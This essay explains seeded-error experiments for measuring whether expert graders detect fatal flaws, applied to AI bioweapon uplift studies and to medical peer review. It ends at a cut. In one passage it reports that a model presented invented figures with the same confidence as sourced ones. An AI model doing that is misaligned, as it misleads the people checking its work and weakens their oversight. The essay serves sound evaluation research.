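# Seeded-error experiments for measuring whether expert graders detect fatal flaws

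## What expert graders decide in uplift studies

In a seeded-error experiment, researchers place known flaws in documents, give the documents to expert reviewers, and count how many of the flaws the reviewers report. Such experiments have tested journal referees, code reviewers and radiologists. The method could also be used in AI safety, where some developers ask experts to read plans for dangerous biological work and judge whether the plans would succeed. No one carries out the plans, so the experts' verdicts are not checked against real results.

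The plans come from uplift studies, which are experiments comparing how well people do a task with an AI system and without it, or with different AI systems. Researchers divide participants into groups, called arms, and give each arm different help. One arm may have only the internet, while another has the internet and a chatbot. The uplift is the difference in how well the arms do. Much of the interest in these studies comes from the worry that people with modest training could misuse a chatbot to gain the kind of knowledge that used to require years in a specialist laboratory.

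Experimenters who want to know whether AI help would let someone make a weapon cannot let participants try to make one, so they usually ask them to write a plan instead. Time is presumably another reason, since participants can write a plan in hours or days, whereas bench work takes weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) observes that the public studies with human participants have mostly dealt with planning on paper and finding information, and that hands-on laboratory studies are rare and tend to be short or to have ten participants or fewer.

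Some studies avoid relying on expert judgement by asking questions with fixed answers, which anyone with the answer key can mark. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten participants without a science background worked through written and multiple-choice tests over two months, and 47 with science training and some programming took on longer coding tasks. A free-form protocol of many steps has no answer key, so someone who knows the field has to read it and decide whether it would work.

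Graders usually do this with a rubric, a written list of criteria and points. Points alone are a poor guide, because a procedure of many dependent steps fails if any one of them fails. For example, the protocol of a clinical trial for a blood-pressure drug may earn nearly every available point for recruitment, dosing, ethics and statistics and still be worthless because the doctors choose which patients get the drug. This is a fatal flaw, one that makes a document's plan fail or leaves its conclusion unsupported however good the rest is. Some rubrics account for such flaws with critical-failure gates, which are items that the rubric's writers judge the whole procedure cannot succeed without.

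### The virology protocol trial for Claude Mythos Preview

The virology protocol trial in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model, centres on a gated rubric. (A system card is the document in which an AI developer reports its tests of a new model.) Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous capabilities, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons with effects far beyond those of past catastrophes. Anthropic's judgement about these thresholds affects the safeguards it applies, such as classifiers that monitor requests in real time and limits on who may be exempt from them. The trial is part of the evidence on known weapons.

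Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, none of them with expertise in bioweapons or biodefence, to write an end-to-end protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The rubric had 96 points and 18 critical-failure gates. There were four arms:

- an internet-only control group of six people;
- ten people with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model;
- twelve people with a version of Mythos Preview without its safeguards;
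- five runs in which that version of Mythos Preview worked as an agent, using tools on its own with no human participant.

The human participants had 16 hours of work over three days. For comparison, Anthropic also gives the result of an earlier trial in which ten people used Claude Opus 4.5, eleven served as controls, and everyone had four days.

Anthropic counts performance as notable if the model-assisted group fails fewer than 10% of the gates on average, which with 18 gates means a mean below 1.8 critical failures per protocol. The agentic runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, the Mythos Preview group 4.3, the Opus 4.5 group 5.6, and the Opus 4.6 group 6.6. The Mythos Preview protocols were significantly better than those of the internet-only group. The best protocols from the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups each had two critical failures, and no participant in the trial produced a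 complete protocol. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap between writing it and carrying it out.

Twelve protocols with 18 gates each make 216 pass-or-fail verdicts. A mean of 4.3 implies about 52 fails and 164 passes. Each pass is either a step that would work or a fatal flaw that no grader reported, and readers can't tell which from the published means. Missed flaws lower the mean towards the 1.8 mark, and false alarms raise it. The comparison between models has the same weakness. Opus 4.6, the later model, has the worse score. Anthropic cautions that trial conditions, including the extra day for the Opus 4.5 groups, may explain some of the differences. A change in who graded the protocols, or in how closely they read them, could have a similar effect.

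Anthropic says almost nothing about the graders. It says that submissions "are graded against a 96-point rubric", but its section on the trial does not state who the graders were, how many there were, whether they knew which arm a protocol came from, or how often they agreed. It says more about the neighbouring trial in the same card, where ten biologists used the model to write catastrophic scenarios and "multiple external expert graders" evaluated the reports independently. In an older Anthropic trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft an acquisition plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) names that trial's grader as Deloitte, a consulting firm, working from a detailed rubric, but this does not show how many flaws the graders would have caught.

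There are reasons to measure how well graders detect errors, though nothing above is evidence that they did badly. Several experts who probed Mythos Preview for Anthropic found that it helps most where the user knows least, and one of them warned that this impression may partly come from the difficulty of recognizing errors outside one's own field. A grader faces the same difficulty whenever a long protocol goes outside their speciality. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model presented derived quantities with equal confidence whether it had sourced, interpolated or invented them, and that the only way to tell was to rederive them independently. A grader with many protocols to read may or may not do that. In the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the model tends to make mistakes that take significant expertise to catch.

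### What became of the measure

Anthropic used the protocol trial before Mythos Preview, including it in the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 as an "ASL-4" trial (ASL-4 is a level in the company's scale of safety measures). It dropped the trial for Mythos 5, where the only evaluations specific to known biological weapons are automated. Expert red teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous help from the model in a structured way, covers known and novel weapons together. Anthropic kept a scenario uplift trial for Mythos 5, now with five teams of three, but lists neither trial for Mythos 5.1. The Mythos 5.1 card explains that Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, and may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place. Neither card therefore reports a later figure on the same scale as the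 4.3 from April 2026.

The Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 cards still report an exercise graded by independent experts, on a defensive problem. Each team paired a biologist with a specialist in language models and had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The biologist was a plant pathologist on the specialist teams and a general microbiologist on the generalist teams. With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled the specialists' advantage and called it the strongest CB-2 signal of any single evaluation. With Mythos 5.1, the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. The Frontier Design Group, which organized the exercise, interpreted this as generalists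 largely overcoming the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agrees.

That reading may well be right, but the two sets of plans would also get similar scores if the generalists' plans contained more flaws that take a specialist to notice and the graders missed them. Anthropic gives an example of such a subtlety, in which the specialists spotted a trade-off between resistance genes acting on connected pathways that the model had not flagged. To choose between the two explanations, we need to know how often these graders notice such flaws when they are present.

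### A single grader and a laboratory bench

The Mythos Preview trial lies somewhere between two other arrangements. In the first, described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one person decides the result. Reflection AI was about to release Beam as an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and wanted to know whether it would help a novice more than Kimi K3, an open-weight model already available. Twenty participants without science degrees, ten per model, had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. A subject-matter expert then graded each protocol pass or fail on 14 weighted indicators. The indicators made up 80% of the final score, and how far the protocol got through the sequence of stages made up the other 20%.

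The Kimi K3 group had a mean score of 6.6 and the Beam group a mean of 0.4, but eight of ten participants scored zero with Kimi K3 and nine of ten did with Beam. One Kimi K3 participant scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Without that participant, the group's mean would drop to roughly 1.1, so the size of the observed difference depends mostly on how one expert graded one document. Reflection AI says that the result is not statistically significant, that without laboratory validation no one knows whether the protocols would work, and that the trial supports only the conclusion that neither model offers novices material help. The trial was one input to the company's rating of Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which means the model causes no material change in the threat relative to comparable open models.

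The experts who wrote the rubric deliberately left out several key indicators so that it would not itself be a source of dangerous information. This precaution is sensible, but it means a protocol could have a fatal flaw on one of the omitted points and still lose no marks for it, even if the grader applied every line of the rubric correctly.

In the second arrangement, participants carry out the work, so assessors judge whether it succeeded rather than predict whether it would. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One arm could use only the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models of the time. Participants worked on five tasks that together model a virology workflow. Success was defined by physical results. In the cell culture task,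 for example, a participant had to carry a standard line of human cells through three consecutive transfers with more than 85% of the cells viable. Assessors applied the criteria without knowing which arm a participant was in.

Five of 76 participants in the internet arm (6.6%) and 4 of 77 in the AI arm (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, a difference that was not significant. The AI arm did somewhat better on cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further through the intermediate steps. The result most relevant to grading came from a cloning task, in which the AI models often produced wrong sequences and named wrong reagents. Participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. A grader reading a written plan has to know enough to spot such an error, but at the bench it counts against the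 participant whether or not anyone notices.

Laboratory trials still cannot replace graders. They test the plan and the participants' skill together, so a sound plan carried out clumsily fails just as a bad plan does. They are also slow and yield few successes. With nine completions among 153 people, the 95% confidence interval for the relative success rate ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a large hindrance to a large help. The participants also worked on stand-ins for the dangerous procedure. Expert assessments of written plans will remain the usual evidence for the procedure itself.

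### Agreement and accuracy

The usual check on expert graders is to have two of them mark the same documents and measure how closely they agree, which is called inter-rater reliability. This helps catch a vague rubric or a careless grader, since two graders who contradict each other on a gate cannot both be right. It does not detect a flaw that both graders miss.

Suppose two graders use a rubric of six gates to grade the protocol for the blood-pressure trial described earlier. The protocol has two fatal flaws. It assigns patients to treatment by the day they arrive, so staff can predict and influence who gets the drug. It also follows patients for only six weeks, although the outcome it is meant to measure, strokes prevented, would take years to show.

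| Gate | Actual state | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough patients for the expected effect | Sound | Pass | Pass |
| Unpredictable assignment to treatment | Flawed | Fail | Fail |
| Same measurements in both groups | Sound | Pass | Pass |
| Follow-up long enough for the outcome | Flawed | Pass | Pass |
| Dose within the safe range | Sound | Pass | Pass |
| Analysis keeps patients in their assigned groups | Sound | Pass | Pass |

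The graders agree on all six gates, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, is at its maximum of 1. Yet both graders missed one of the two fatal flaws. Any formula for agreement uses only the last two columns, and the error is visible only when those are compared with the second column. Adding a third grader who missed the same flaw would keep agreement perfect without revealing the error.

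Agreement between graders depends on whether they miss the same flaws. Suppose two graders each catch a fraction *d* of the flaws. If their misses are independent, they both catch a given flaw with probability *d*² and both miss it with probability (1 − *d*)², so for *d* = 0.9 they agree on 82% of the flaws. Two graders who catch only half of the flaws, but the same half, agree on 100%. Choosing graders by their agreement would therefore favor the weaker pair.

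Several graders can plausibly miss the same flaw. Graders from the same field have had similar training and tend to check similar things, and they may all be reading outside their speciality at the same point in a document. They also use the same rubric. If its writers have left out a requirement, as in the Beam trial, conscientious graders will overlook it however many of them there are.

### The simplest seeded-error experiment

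In a real uplift study, the comparison lacks a column for the actual state of each gate. A seeded-error experiment supplies that column by construction. The experimenters start with documents they have good reason to think are sound and deliberately write a flaw, called a seeded error, into some of them. (A natural error is one that the document's author made unintentionally.) They record where each seeded error is and why it is fatal in a confidential seed key. They leave the other documents unchanged as clean controls. Graders then receive all the documents in mixed order, with the same rubric, instructions and time as in the real study, and the experimenters compare the graders' reports with the key.

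A seeded-error experiment measures two rates for each grader. The detection rate is the share of the flaws present that the grader reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the grader reports as flawed. Suppose a grader reads twenty clinical trial protocols, ten with one seeded fatal flaw each and ten that are sound. If she finds the seeded flaw in seven of the flawed protocols and reports two of the sound ones as flawed, her detection rate is 70% and her false-alarm rate is 20%.

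Without the clean controls, the 70% would be hard to interpret, because a grader who rejected every protocol unread would have a detection rate of 100%. Only the controls would show that his false-alarm rate was also 100%. Uplift studies also need the false-alarm rate because severe graders make every arm's plans look unworkable, which a developer may take as reassurance about its model. Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. Anthropic acknowledges that the scoring in one of its automated evaluations may exclude some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not work.

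With a gated rubric, the gates without a seeded error can serve as clean controls, provided they really are sound. If each protocol has 18 gates and one seeded error, ten protocols give a grader ten chances to detect a flaw and 170 chances to raise a false alarm. Scoring by gate also depends on the seed key's record of where each error is. Suppose the seeded flaw is in how patients are assigned to treatment, and a grader fails the protocol only because she dislikes its budget. She has reached the right verdict without detecting the flaw, so scoring by document gives her credit, while scoring by gate records a miss and a false alarm.

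Ten seeded errors are enough to explain the design, but too few to measure a grader's detection rate. Catching seven of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to about 89% (95% interval). Seeding more errors narrows that range but doesn't ensure that the planted flaws are fatal. A grader who ignores a misnumbered appendix, for example, hasn't missed anything that matters to an uplift study.

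## What makes a flaw fatal, and how to plant one

A flaw is fatal if the plan would fail even with everything else in the document sound, and would work once the flaw was corrected. For example, the predictable assignment in the blood-pressure trial is fatal because nurses who know which drug comes next may hold back frail patients until the standard drug comes up. If fewer people then have strokes on the new drug, the reason could be that they were healthier to begin with. Careful measurement and a large sample don't remove that doubt, but hiding the next assignment from the nurses does.

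Whether a flaw is fatal depends on who carries out the plan and what counts as success, so the experimenters have to settle both in advance. They also need a threshold, because few plans are certain to work and few flaws make success impossible. For a laboratory procedure, they might call a flaw fatal if it cuts the chance of success from 80% to under 5% when someone with a stated level of training makes up to three attempts.

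Most faults in a document are not fatal. A major weakness lowers the chance of success or weakens the conclusion, but it doesn't rule out success or invalidate the conclusion. If a drug trial recruits 15% fewer patients than planned, for example, it can still estimate the drug's effect, but less precisely. A minor error, such as a wrong date in the reference list, affects neither the chance of success nor the strength of the conclusion. Other choices, such as which brand of blood-pressure monitor to buy, are matters of taste, on which competent people can differ without being wrong. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) drew a similar line in *FLAWS* when they planted errors in machine-learning papers. They wanted errors that invalidate a paper's claims, and distinguished these from "limitations" such as irrelevant citations or too few supporting experiments.

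### Hard cases

A competent person would notice and repair some wrong steps while working. If the protocol schedules a visit for 31 February, the clinic will pick another day. Laboratory workers make larger repairs. According to Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, scientists usually start from a published protocol and get it to work by trial and error, adjusting it for their instruments, swapping reagents and tuning times and concentrations. A repairable error is fatal only for people who would follow the instruction as written or couldn't work out what to put in its place, so it may stop a novice but barely delay a specialist. Graders are specialists and may correct such an error in their heads without reporting it, so the experimenters have to tell them whom to imagine doing the work.

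A step may also have a backup. Suppose the pharmacy packs both drugs in identical numbered bottles. A nurse who sees which bottle comes next still doesn't know what is in it, so she can't steer frail patients towards one drug. If everything else in the trial is sound, the predictable list is then not a fatal flaw.

If the trial loses both protections, it has two flaws that are fatal only together. Let *S*(*X*) be 1 if the plan works when it contains the set of flaws *X*, and 0 if it fails. A flaw *f* is fatal if *S*(∅) = 1 and *S*({*f*}) = 0. The trial works with either the visible list *f* or the recognizable drugs *g*, so *S*({*f*}) = *S*({*g*}) = 1, but it fails with both, so *S*({*f*, *g*}) = 0. The simplest solution is to record the pair as one seeded error and credit graders who explain how the two combine. Plans can also fail because many weaknesses add up. If ten independent weaknesses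 each have a 10% chance of ruining a plan, it succeeds only about 35% of the time, even though a grader who reports no fatal flaw would be correct.

The same test applies to a missing step, where the correction is to restore it. Most omissions aren't flaws, because every protocol leaves out things that trained readers do without being told. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for repairing laboratory protocols and turning them into instructions for people and machines. To plant an omission, the researchers delete an operation only if it creates a state that a later step depends on. This rule is useful, but experimenters must still ask whether the person carrying out the plan would supply the step anyway.

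Experts may disagree about whether a flaw is fatal, and the majority can be wrong. *Biocoder*, a paper on a programming language for biology protocols, describes a protocol for extracting plant DNA whose sixth step was to "repeat the extraction". In an informal poll of dozens of biologists, the common interpretation was to go back to step 4. The protocol's author meant step 3, which could change the outcome. A panel reviewing this protocol might have approved it by a large majority. When experts dispute a flaw, the experimenters can run the procedure, if that is safe and affordable, or leave the flaw out. If they leave out every disputed flaw, only clear-cut ones remain, and graders probably do better on those than on flaws that divide their field.

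### Choosing the base document

Experimenters need to start from a document they have good reason to think is sound. Successful use of the document is strong evidence that it is. For TroubleshootingBench, a test OpenAI reports in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols they had personally used in the laboratory. Xi and colleagues relied on peer review, using papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Peer review is weaker evidence, since referees miss errors too.

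The document should also be new to the graders, who might otherwise remember the correct version. Because Xi and colleagues were testing AI models, they chose recent papers that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. To avoid the same problem with trainee neurologists, Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017), in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, chose older articles, from 2004 to 2007, that the trainees were unlikely to have read. They got permission from the journal and the corresponding authors before adding errors, a courtesy that also matters for anyone who plans to publish the altered versions.

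For the worked example, suppose the base document is the protocol of a completed blood-pressure trial that ran as planned and whose result later trials reproduced. Patients and staff can see which drug each patient takes, so the trial has no blinding to protect it if its allocation becomes predictable.

Before anyone changes the protocol, specialists who will not serve as graders read it for natural errors, with as much time as they want. A natural fatal flaw would disqualify the document, because the plan would fail with or without the seeded error. If smaller natural errors go unrecorded, a grader who reports one appears to have raised a false alarm. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers without first checking the papers for existing problems. He could count how many planted errors each AI reviewer caught, but he could not tell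 whether its other comments were right, and he reports no false-alarm rate. If the specialists found that the sample-size calculation in the blood-pressure protocol used an outdated stroke rate, the experimenters would correct it in every version.

### Listing candidates and setting how subtle they are

The experimenters next list possible flaws by type, so that the set isn't limited to whatever they think of first. Checklists are a convenient source. Wong and colleagues created ten errors per manuscript by breaking reporting guidelines such as CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomized trials. Litvak drew on checklists to build a taxonomy of 62 kinds of error in experimental psychology. Li and colleagues used four rules to create errors in laboratory protocols: replace a reagent or setting with an incompatible one, delete a critical step, make two distant steps inconsistent, or make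 an essential instruction too vague to follow. For the blood-pressure trial, the list might include predictable allocation, follow-up that is too short, different ways of diagnosing strokes in the two groups, and an analysis that drops patients who stop taking the new drug. The experimenters then apply the counterfactual test to each candidate and keep those that seem fatal.

Experimenters then decide how hard each flaw should be to notice. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors they classed as subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle mathematical error was a wrong sign on a minor term, and a blatant one was a dimensional absurdity, such as adding a length to a time. Among general errors, a typo was subtle, a mismatch between methods and results was clear, and a contradiction between the abstract and the body of the paper was blatant. The researchers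 caution that the levels are comparable only within a type of error, so a subtle citation error may be harder or easier to find than a subtle numerical one.

On this scale, more important flaws are also easier to see, so a grader may skip a typo because it is hard to spot or because it doesn't matter. To measure whether graders detect fatal flaws, experimenters must keep a flaw's consequence the same and vary only its visibility. The table does this for the blood-pressure trial, using invented wording.

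| Version | What the protocol says | What the grader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sound original | A statistician at the coordinating centre generates the allocation list by computer and keeps it there. After a patient consents, the clinic telephones the centre, which registers the patient and then names the drug. Treatment starts within two days. | Accept it |
| Obvious flaw | Clinics give the new drug to patients who enrol on odd dates and the standard drug to patients who enrol on even dates. Treatment starts within two days. | Know that staff must not be able to predict assignments |
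| Subtle flaw | A statistician at the coordinating centre generates the allocation list by computer and sends each clinic its section. After a patient consents, the nurse gives the drug on the next line and registers the patient with the centre. Treatment starts within two days. | Work out that the nurse can read the next line before she invites anyone |
| Deletion | A statistician at the coordinating centre generates the allocation list by computer. Treatment starts within two days. | Notice that nothing keeps the list from the nurses |

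The obvious and subtle versions are equally damaging because in both, the nurses can know every assignment in advance. The subtle version is harder to detect because it keeps the reassuring mention of a statistician and a computer, and the allocation really is random.

### Insertion and deletion

To catch a deletion, a grader has to notice that something is missing rather than spot a mistake in the text. Litvak turned to deletions because his first errors were so basic that AI models caught them too easily for the test to be useful. He removed a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis required, and he cut the sentence in another paper that explained how the researchers calculated their main measure. Every AI system he tried missed seven of his 100 errors, and all seven were deletions.

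It is harder to be sure that a deletion is fatal. Litvak also removed a paper's statements that the researchers had preregistered their plans and reported all their measures. Without those statements, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the best, but the study may still be sound. A reviewer who doesn't mention the omission has missed a reason to ask questions, which is less serious than missing a proven failure.

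The deletion in the blood-pressure protocol is similarly ambiguous. Staff at an experienced trial centre would probably restore the telephone call without being told, but a beginner might pin the list to the clinic wall, so the deletion is fatal for the beginner and perhaps not for the trial centre. In the report of a finished trial, the same deletion would leave readers unsure whether the nurses had seen the list, so the written report would not support its conclusion even if the trial had been run perfectly. Experimenters who use deletions should tell graders whether to judge only what is written or to assume normal good practice.

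### Writing the flaw into the document

A trial protocol describes its allocation method in several places, such as the summary, the flow chart, the staff duties and the consent form. If the experimenters change only one of these, the document contradicts itself. A grader may report the contradiction without recognizing that predictable allocation would ruin the trial, and the experimenters would then have to guess whether to give credit. They avoid this by changing every passage that mentions the method. They also renumber steps after a deletion, match the author's style, and check that the file contains no editing history.

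Li and colleagues applied strict limits for the same reason. When they deleted a step, they kept the content and order of the remaining steps, apart from any renumbering. When they replaced a reagent or a setting, they kept the number of steps and all unrelated values the same. Each altered protocol contained one planted error. Zubeldia and colleagues wanted twelve errors per paper but divided them among three copies, so that each copy had about as many errors as they would expect in a real paper. For fatal flaws, one per document is best, because a grader who has found one reason to reject a plan has little incentive to look for another.

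### Confirming that the flaw is fatal

Experts who neither wrote the flaw nor will serve as graders then examine it. Their task is easier than the graders' because they know where the change is, can compare both versions, and have no time limit. This is the reason for relying on them even though the experiment exists because experts may miss flaws. They can still share a mistaken belief about what works, which only carrying out the plan would reveal.

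Before any discussion, each expert answers whether the altered passage is wrong, whether it would make the plan fail even if everything else were sound, and whether the intended user would fix it. Suppose the experimenters had drafted another version in which the computer assigns patients in pairs, one to each drug. A nurse who knew this could predict the second assignment in every pair, or half of all assignments. If one expert called that fatal and another called it a major weakness, the experimenters would drop that version.

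Published error sets have usually had lighter checks than this. Li and colleagues generated about 4,000 altered protocols and kept 2,400 after automated screening, 2,000 of which formed the test set. Five reviewers with doctorates and roughly three to five years of laboratory experience examined 400 of the 2,000. They checked that the error was of the labelled type and in the recorded place, that the reference correction restored a coherent protocol, and that nothing unrelated had changed. Litvak spot-checked his 100 errors and says he is somewhat uneasy that a few may be wrong. Spot checks are reasonable when the aim is to rank AI systems on thousands of items. A study of human graders might use only forty flaws. With so few, two bad ones would lower a perfect grader's measured detection rate to 95%, and a panel can review them all.

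### The seed key and the clean controls

The experimenters write the seed key before any grader sees a document. For the subtle version of the blood-pressure protocol, the entry might read:

- **Location:** the section on allocation, with matching changes in the summary, flow chart, staff duties and patient form.
- **Change:** the original and altered wording, side by side.
- **Type and level:** predictable allocation, subtle.
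- **Why it is fatal:** nurses can see the next assignment before choosing whom to invite, and nothing disguises the drugs.
- **What counts as detection:** any comment that staff can foresee assignments. A remark that the randomization "could be clearer" does not count.

The last line prevents later arguments about scoring. Because graders write in their own words, someone scoring their comments without a rule fixed in advance may be generous to a grader with a good reputation.

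If experimenters edit only the seeded documents, a grader might succeed by noticing traces of editing instead of the flaw. The experimenters can therefore make small edits to the clean controls too, such as moving a clinic visit from Tuesday to Wednesday, and have the panel confirm that these are harmless.

The experimenters also have to decide who reads which version. Zubeldia and colleagues gave each AI reviewer a clean copy of every paper and three seeded ones, which works because software can review each copy afresh. A human grader who saw two versions of the same trial would compare them. With twelve base documents in four versions each, the experimenters can divide the graders into four groups and rotate the versions. Each grader then reads all twelve trials once, three as clean controls and three with each kind of flaw, and the four groups together cover every version of every trial.

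### The 397 errors in radiology reports

Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025) followed many of these steps in *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*. Four board-certified radiologists at a German university hospital produced 120 reports modelled on real ones, 30 each for X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. A radiology resident inserted errors into 100 of them and left 20 unchanged as controls. The four radiologists then reviewed the altered reports and decided by consensus which errors to keep. The final set had 397 errors, between two and seven per report.

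The errors were of five types: 101 discrepancies between the findings and the concluding impression, 86 typographical errors, 76 numerical errors, 71 errors of interpretation, and 63 additions or omissions of words in the impression that changed the meaning. Three readers searched the texts for natural errors and settled their differences by consensus.

The consensus review is a strength because it covered the whole set and removed errors that the radiologists found unsuitable. However, the reviewers were not independent of one another. The radiologists who vetted the planted errors had also written the reports, and the only readers who searched for natural errors were two of those radiologists and the resident who had planted the errors. People tend to overlook mistakes in their own writing, so some natural errors may have remained in the reports.

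The set also wasn't built to measure detection of fatal flaws. More than a fifth of the errors are typographical, and Salam and colleagues sorted errors by type rather than consequence, even though a transposed letter may be harmless and naming the wrong body part in the impression could lead to the wrong treatment. The errors are dense, at about one for every 50 words. The experiment gives no detection rate for radiologists because it tested only AI models from 2024, whose detection rates ran from 73% to 88%.

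### BioLP-bench and its human baseline

BioLP-bench, which Igor Ivanov published in 2024, is closer to what uplift studies need because it uses laboratory protocols and defines errors by their consequences. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's risk assessment of one of its AI models, describes the task as finding mistakes that would make an experiment fail while ignoring changes that don't affect the outcome. Like edited clean controls, these benign changes mean that noticing an altered line isn't enough to identify an error. The protocols cover eleven common techniques, including PCR, which copies DNA, and DNA sequencing. Readers answer in their own words, and an AI model marks the answers.

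xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives a human baseline of 38% for BioLP-bench. The company's own models, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, scored 47% and 37%, results that are now of historical interest only. If the human figure is a fair measure of experts, they miss more than three in five failure-causing mistakes even when finding the mistake is the whole task. But Ivanov has said that he used graduate students because of limited funds, and xAI cautions that baselines of this sort probably underestimate people with experience in the particular area. The score also can't separate a missed flaw from a disputed one. Someone who considers the planted mistake harmless, and has good reasons, gets the same zero as someone who never noticed it.

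TroubleshootingBench produced a similar figure with more senior people. The scientists who supplied its 52 protocols wrote three questions about each, every one with a realistic error and a description of the failed result. Other experts reviewed the questions, and twelve further experts with PhDs tried to answer them. The 80th-percentile score was 36.4%, so most of the twelve found the cause of the failure in little more than a third of cases or fewer. They knew that something had gone wrong and what the result looked like, whereas a grader of an untried plan knows neither. Faulty questions are a less likely explanation for the low scores than in BioLP-bench, because experts had reviewed them. However, the protocols were unpublished and the errors involved hands-on details, so the scores may mostly reflect how hard it is to judge a procedure one has never carried out.

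## What peer reviewers caught when errors were planted

Medical journals have run seeded-error experiments on hundreds of reviewers at a time, and the reviewers typically reported between a quarter and a third of the major errors. Like graders in uplift studies, these reviewers each read a technical document alone and judge from the text whether the work is sound. The main difference is that journal reviewers write free comments, whereas many graders go through a rubric item by item.

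### Two experiments from 1998

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, tested whether reviewers work better when they don't know who wrote a paper or when they must sign their reports. They took a paper accepted by the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, added eight areas of weakness and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. Four groups covered the combinations of hidden or visible authors and signed or unsigned reports. A fifth group received the paper as a routine review and didn't know about the study.

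The 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Group means ranged from 1.7 to 2.1 and did not differ significantly. However, hiding the authors' names may have changed the verdicts. Reviewers who didn't know who the authors were had about half the odds of recommending rejection (95% interval 0.3 to 1.0) but found about as many weaknesses as the others, so verdicts can apparently depend on more than the flaws reviewers find.

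In *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues describe inventing an entire paper for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. It reported a fictitious trial in which intravenous propranolol relieved migraine, and it contained ten major and thirteen minor errors. The journal sent it to 262 reviewers and received 203 reviews, 199 of which included a recommendation.

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
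|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |

On average, the 199 reviewers found about 34% of the major errors and 23% of the minor ones. Those who found more errors were more likely to recommend rejection, but even they reported only about 40% of the major errors.

The paper's conclusions also did not follow from its results, which is reason enough to reject a paper, but 68% of the reviewers did not realize this. About 65 reviewers did, and 117 recommended rejection, so at least 50 or so must have recommended it without identifying this flaw. They gave the right verdict, but they might not have rejected a paper with only this flaw.

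### The *BMJ*'s three test papers

The *BMJ* later ran a larger experiment to test whether training helps reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, started from three published randomized trials about ways of organizing clinical work, such as keeping medical records. They chose subjects that apply to every area of health care so that no reviewer would be far outside their own field. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and gave each paper nine major and five minor errors.

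The researchers assessed 1,256 reviewers, and just under half agreed to take part. They randomized these participants to a day of face-to-face training, a self-taught package sent by post, or no training. Everyone reviewed the first paper before any training. The second paper followed two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after that.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports results for 607 randomized reviewers. On average, they found 2.58 of nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). They found a smaller share of the minor errors, averaging between 0.85 and 1.09 of five, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, Houghton's (2022) commentary on academic publishing. Houghton also reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper.

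The slow rise in the means is weak evidence that reviewers learned from practice. Weaker reviewers tended to drop out. Those who stopped after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, against 2.67 for those who continued, so the mean would have risen even if nobody had improved. The papers also seem to have differed in difficulty, because the untrained group averaged 2.13 errors found in the second paper and 2.71 in the third.

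Reviewers found some kinds of error more readily than others. In all three papers, they reported biased randomization most often. Courses on clinical trials warn against this flaw, which is the same kind as the predictable allocation in the blood-pressure protocol. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Reviewers were particularly poor at detecting errors about the study's context, and Schroter and colleagues advise editors not to assume that reviewers will detect most major errors. A grader's average detection rate can therefore hide large differences between kinds of flaw. If most plans in an uplift study fail on one kind of step, the study needs the graders' detection rate for flaws in that kind of step.

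Some features of the experiment could have biased the results in either direction. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, and they were not paid. Some searched the literature and found that the papers came from published articles. A few of these reviewers assumed that the work must be sound, while others realized that it had been altered and looked harder. Schroter and colleagues doubt that any of this would overturn their conclusions, and the similar results from the two 1998 experiments support that view.

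A bigger problem with applying these figures to graders is that none of the experiments included a control paper without planted errors, so they didn't measure how often reviewers object to sound work.

### What training changed

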